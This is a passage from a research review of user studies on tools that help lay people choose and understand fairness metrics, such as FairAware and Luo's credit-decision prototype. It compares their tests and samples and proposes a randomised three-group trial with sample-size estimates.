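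| Using FairAware | 70 | 71 minutes, online, alone | Invented job seekers | Worst-off group named, confidence, workload | 9 questions, before and after | None |

Eight of the thirteen studies did not test understanding, and eight had no second group or tool to compare the results with. The survey of written rules and the FairFuse experiment had both a test and a comparison, but the researchers chose the metric. The Zurich experiment compared guided with unguided choice, but checked only whether people could do the calculation. No single study let lay people choose or define a metric, tested whether they understood it, and also compared them with people who had done the same thing another way.

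### Many people for easy tasks, few for hard ones

A researcher was present in six of the studies, which had 105 participants in total, nine of them data scientists. They include every study where people ranked metrics, built criteria or tried a formula builder. The large samples come from tasks that are easier to run online, such as picking the more discriminatory of two algorithms. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about how hundreds of people make simple choices, but very little about how people do the harder tasks without a researcher present.

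Almost everyone took part only once. The *EARN Fairness* participants met again after their solo sessions, but to negotiate rather than repeat the task. The studies can't show whether people would pick the same metric a month later, or whether the confusion many FairAware users reported at first would wear off.

Six of the thirteen studies are about loans, and three of those use the same 1,000 German records from the 1970s. Luo chose credit because most people can reason about it without special knowledge, which is sensible for a first study. But preferences may not carry over to other fields. Equalized odds had the most support in the child welfare interviews and little in the credit studies, and nobody knows how much of that difference comes from the field. Reusing one dataset also repeats its faults. The German data doesn't reliably record sex, but all three studies used it to show people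 comparisons of men and women.

Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow co-wrote six of the thirteen studies, and Yuri Nakao of Fujitsu co-wrote five. Because of this overlap, each tool could draw on the last. For example, participants in one credit study wanted custom metrics, and the next study provided modules for building them. But the overlap also means the studies aren't independent checks on one another. If another team rewrote the explanations of the eight metrics and repeated the ranking exercise, it would be clearer whether people like conditional statistical parity itself or liked the way one group of researchers described it.

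### Two test scores that can't be compared

Luo's participants averaged 88.9% on their test, while the median for FairAware's users was 43.2%. The two tests have very little in common, so these scores are not evidence that people learn twice as much by building criteria as by using a dashboard.

| | Criteria from modules | FairAware |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10, all multiple choice | 9, six of them open |
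| Subject | Fairness concepts in general | Mostly the dashboard's overall score |
| Preparation | A long session with a researcher | A nine-minute tutorial and 17 minutes of tasks, alone |
| People | 18, of whom 14 had degrees | 70, recruited online |

Guessing explains part of the gap. If each of Luo's questions had four options, someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Guessing would then account for 14 of the 46 points between the two scores. The remaining 32 points could come from differences in the subject, the help given or the participants, and the data can't separate these.

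The tests also differ in how hard their designers meant them to be. Verheyden and colleagues used a pilot to adjust the difficulty of FairAware's test so that scores would not cluster at the top or bottom. This makes the test good at distinguishing between users, but the median of 43% partly reflects that adjustment and doesn't mean that people understood 43% of what they needed to know. Luo's test may have been too easy to distinguish between users, since an average near 90% leaves little room for higher scores.

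Neither test has a meaningful pass mark yet. To set one, researchers would have to show that people who score above it later choose metrics that match their aims. FairAware's scores did not even predict who could name the worst-off group.

### Earlier tests of understanding

When introducing FairAware, Verheyden and colleagues claim that studies of earlier prototypes for non-technical users had not tested whether people understood the metrics or could use them to find bias. This is true of the three prototypes they discuss (FairHIL, FEE and the Fairness Elicitation Interface), but not of all earlier work. Luo had tested participants' understanding earlier the same year, and the 2023 FairFuse experiment gave lay users tasks with right answers.

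Earlier studies gave tests with right answers to people with technical training. In *FairSight*, Ahn and Lin (2019) asked 20 people, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, to use two tools to find specific information about fairness. *FairPlay* (2025) cites a study of the tool Silva, whose users could interpret diagrams of how features influence one another.

FairAware's study is the only one in the table that tested lay users before and after they used a fairness tool without a researcher's help, and compared their answers with their confidence.

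### What reviews of similar tools have found

Fairness tools for non-experts are one type of what researchers call responsible-AI tools, which also include checklists, documentation templates and software for finding ethical problems in AI systems. Evaluation is weak across the whole category.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) selected 27 of 243 tools for close study, along with 37 publications about them. They chose the tools for variety, so their counts don't represent all such tools. Their main finding is that researchers mostly test usability (how easily people can use a tool) and rarely test effectiveness (whether using it brings about the change it was made for). Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly.

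Like the studies in the table, many evaluations used small samples recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they often reused the same public datasets, including German Credit and the COMPAS records. Researchers usually watched one person using a tool alone, although people at work would use it in a team with a manager. A data scientist who easily measures a gap between groups in a study may still fail to persuade anyone at work to act on it, and the same could happen to a loan officer with a well-made metric.

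A larger and newer review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), examined 226 tools and found some form of validation for 82 of them, or 36.3%. A hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough to count as validation, so the share of tools tested on people must be lower.

Of the 82 validated tools, 78% serve developers. Only nine (11.0%) serve end-users, the people who use a system's output in their work, and eight (9.8%) serve the communities that a system affects. Some tools may be in both groups. The people whom fairness tools for non-experts are meant to help therefore have the fewest validated tools of any kind.

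Berman and colleagues recommend that designers write down a theory of change, a chain of steps through which a tool is supposed to have its effect. One for a lay fairness tool might run as follows:

1. Users understand the metrics.
2. They choose or build a criterion that expresses what they want.
3. The bank or employer applies the criterion to its system.
4. The system's decisions become fairer in the way the users meant.

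The studies in the table provide some evidence about the first step and scattered examples of the second. Participants' pooled corrections made a loan model fairer by one measure, but probably not in a way they intended. Steps three and four would require an organisation willing to act on the results.

### Why researchers test so little

One practical reason is that many of the tools, including FairHIL and Luo's prototype, were unfinished when people tried them. Running a large trial of an unfinished tool would waste money, because the designers will probably change it as soon as they see the results. Berman and colleagues make a related point about software already in use. Experiments assume that the software being tested stays the same, but software teams keep updating theirs.

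Sessions with a researcher are also expensive, mostly because of the work that follows. Luo's 18 sessions produced about 30 hours of recordings. The researchers corrected the transcripts by hand, three of them drew up a list of themes, and two applied it separately to every transcript and then settled their differences. This work grows in proportion to the number of participants. Online studies avoid most of it. FairAware's participants earned £9 an hour, so 70 sessions of 71 minutes cost about £750 before the recruitment website's fees.

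Researchers who want to test whether people understand fairness metrics have no ready-made test like NASA-TLX for workload or the System Usability Scale for usability. They have to write their own, and these can be unreliable, as the second quiz in the survey of written rules was.

Publishing habits make the problem worse. Berman and colleagues cite an older criticism of user-interface research, the "usability trap", in which researchers believe they need a usability experiment to get published, however flawed it may be. A new tool with a small user study is enough for a paper, while a careful trial of someone else's older tool probably looks less original, although it would often be more useful. In nearly all of the studies in the table, the designers of the tool or method also tested it.

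Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that designers who have consulted the relevant people may not feel the need to validate their tools. Loan officers helped design FairHIL, and HR employees helped design FairAware. Such collaboration makes a tool more likely to address the right problem, but people who have discussed a design for months can't show whether a newcomer will understand it.

### Do specialists do better?

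No study has given specialists and lay people the same test of fairness metrics. FairAware's 43.2% looks poor partly because people assume, without proof, that a data scientist would score much higher. Research on specialists alone suggests that they make many mistakes too.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. The 11 had an average of three years' machine learning experience, and all had encountered fairness problems at work. Each built a model to predict which Portuguese pupils needed extra tutoring, then tried to find and fix unfairness in it while thinking aloud. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners. They report that practitioners fell into known traps and misused the toolkits, largely because their employers gave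 them little time for fairness work. Practitioners also wanted help explaining the results to nontechnical colleagues.

The students in Ahn and Lin's experiment had an easier job. After a 25-minute tutorial on the two tools and 15 minutes to explore them, they only had to point to the right information on the screen. They were right 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with Google's What-If Tool. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the questions came from the same list of tasks that Ahn and Lin designed FairSight around. But the What-If Tool result is informative even without the comparison, because it shows that people who knew machine learning failed to find one answer in five in a well-known tool.

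What a tool displays can also influence specialists. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose between three models that detect abusive comments. Which models the practitioners considered fair depended on whether they saw group or individual metrics. The experiments on charts and text found the same kind of effect among lay people.

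In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), few AI practitioners reported using explicit fairness metrics in their work. Many relied on general performance measures such as accuracy, or had no formal check. Accuracy can be a poor substitute for a fairness metric, as the example of equal accuracy in child welfare showed.

Specialists would probably beat lay people on a test of calculations, but they may be no better at knowing which comparison matters. One user of *FairVizARD*, the ride-sharing tool, noticed on its map that an algorithm gave poor service to Harlem and Inwood, and objected because more black people and other people of colour live there. The user needed to know Manhattan to make that objection. All 18 users had taken a course in algorithms, but they wouldn't have learned there who lives in those neighbourhoods.

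### What can be right or wrong about a metric

Nakao and colleagues gave the most serious argument against testing, which is that fairness is too subjective. The argument holds for one question, since no answer key can settle whether a bank should prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity.

A researcher can check whether a user said that everyone able to repay should have the same chance of a loan, and whether a formula compares those people. Neither check requires an opinion about fairness, because the standard comes from the user.

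A matching task would do this. Before participants see any metrics, they say in their own words what they think is fair and then judge pairs of outcomes, such as these two ways of deciding on 200 loan applications:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **First set of decisions** | | |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Approved, of all 100 applicants | 60% | 50% |
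| **Second set of decisions** | | |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Approved, of all 100 applicants | 55% | 55% |

Someone who wants equal chances for people able to repay should find the first set fairer. If that person later selects demographic parity, the software will rate the second set as fairer, immediately showing the mismatch between their judgment and the metric they chose. Both sets approve 110 people, so a participant can't be choosing one because it grants more loans.

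One pair proves little, since people guess and change their minds. Suppose each participant judges twelve pairs, and a metric passes if it agrees with at least nine of the judgements. A metric unrelated to the participant's views would pass about 7% of the time. A metric that captured those views would pass 84–97% of the time if people gave inconsistent answers 10–18% of the time, as in the kidney experiment.

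The task works equally well for a new formula, because the software only has to calculate which set of decisions is fairer by that formula. The task would have to change for rules about features, such as those many of Luo's participants wrote. Two sets of decisions don't show whether a model used the applicant's telephone, so each pair would have to describe two models and the features they use.

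A mismatch isn't always an error, because the participant may have learned something about the metrics and changed their mind, which is a good reason to use such a tool. The researcher should show people the pairs on which they and their metric disagree and ask which answer they want to keep. Two people who don't know what the participant chose could also read the original statement and decide which set of decisions fits it. This would catch participants who misread the numbers in every pair.

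### A trial with three groups

The matching task could be the main measure in a randomised trial. Participants should be people these systems make decisions about, and many should have no degree, since education made a large difference in the survey of written rules. After stating their aims and judging the pairs, they would be randomly assigned to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants would use | What the group is for |
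|---|---|---|
| Software | The tool, alone | Shows what people manage without help |
| Paper | Cards explaining the same metrics, and a form for the choice | Shows whether the software adds anything |
| Helper | The tool and a trained helper | Shows how much depends on another person |

The paper group matters because a well-written card might work as well as a dashboard. Luo already used cards to explain the eight metrics, and these would be easy to adapt. The helper group needs several helpers, because a trial with only one would partly measure that person's talent for explaining. Each participant should use only one version. *FairVizARD*'s users each tried two displays and tended to prefer the second, probably because they knew the data better by then.

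All three groups would also answer transfer questions, which ask people to apply what they have learned to a new situation. People who learned about metrics through loans might read about an employer who hires five additional qualified women and changes nothing else, then say which gaps between men and women will change. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps will change, because demographic parity compares all applicants and equal opportunity compares the qualified ones. The predictive equality gap will stay the same, because that metric compares only unqualified applicants. Someone who had only memorised the loan definitions would find this question hard.

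Participants should answer one version of these questions before any tutorial and a different, equally difficult version at the end, so that the results show what they learned and not just the effect of practice.

A few weeks later, participants would judge new pairs and choose a metric again without looking at their earlier answers. Some will have forgotten what the metrics mean, while others will remember but want something different. Researchers can distinguish these groups only by using the judgements of the pairs. If a person's judgements have stayed the same but their choice of metric has changed, they have probably forgotten what the metric means.

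#### How many people it needs

Of FairAware's 70 users, 42 (60%) correctly named the worst-off group. A sample this small leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 48% to 71%. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that fails half of its users and with one that works for seven in ten.

Comparing groups takes many more people. Suppose that 60% of the paper group and 75% of the software group end up with a metric that matches their aims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs

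n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the standard of significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula gives about 150 people per group, or 450 in all. Comparing the software group with both of the others requires a stricter standard and about 180 people per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% against 70%, would take about 350 per group. By the same formula, FairAware's comparison of 35 HR employees with 35 job seekers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 60% against 88%.

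The repeat session requires recruiting more people than this because some won't return. *WeBuildAI* lost 8 of its 23 participants over a year. If a group lost the same share, it would have to start with about 230 people to finish with 150. Fewer people should drop out over a gap of a few weeks.

Most of the cost would come from the helper group, whose 150 sessions of 95 minutes each would take one person about 238 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Paying all 450 participants would cost about £4,800 if the first session were as long as FairAware's and paid at the same hourly rate. This is far more than any team in the table spent on helping people one at a time, but a normal research grant could cover it. Several teams could share the work and produce comparable results if they agreed on the same pairs and questions.

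Giving the same test to a group of data scientists would cost little more and would replace the assumption about specialists with a measured result. It would also be best for someone other than the tool's designers to run the trial.

Such a trial would still take place under artificial conditions. Berman and colleagues distinguish between whether a tool can work in a study and whether it makes a difference in use, and only an organisation that makes real decisions can supply evidence of the second. A lender could agree in advance to measure its system by the criteria participants chose, publish the results and explain any it declined to act on. People might also set their thresholds differently if they knew a strict one could prevent someone from getting a loan.
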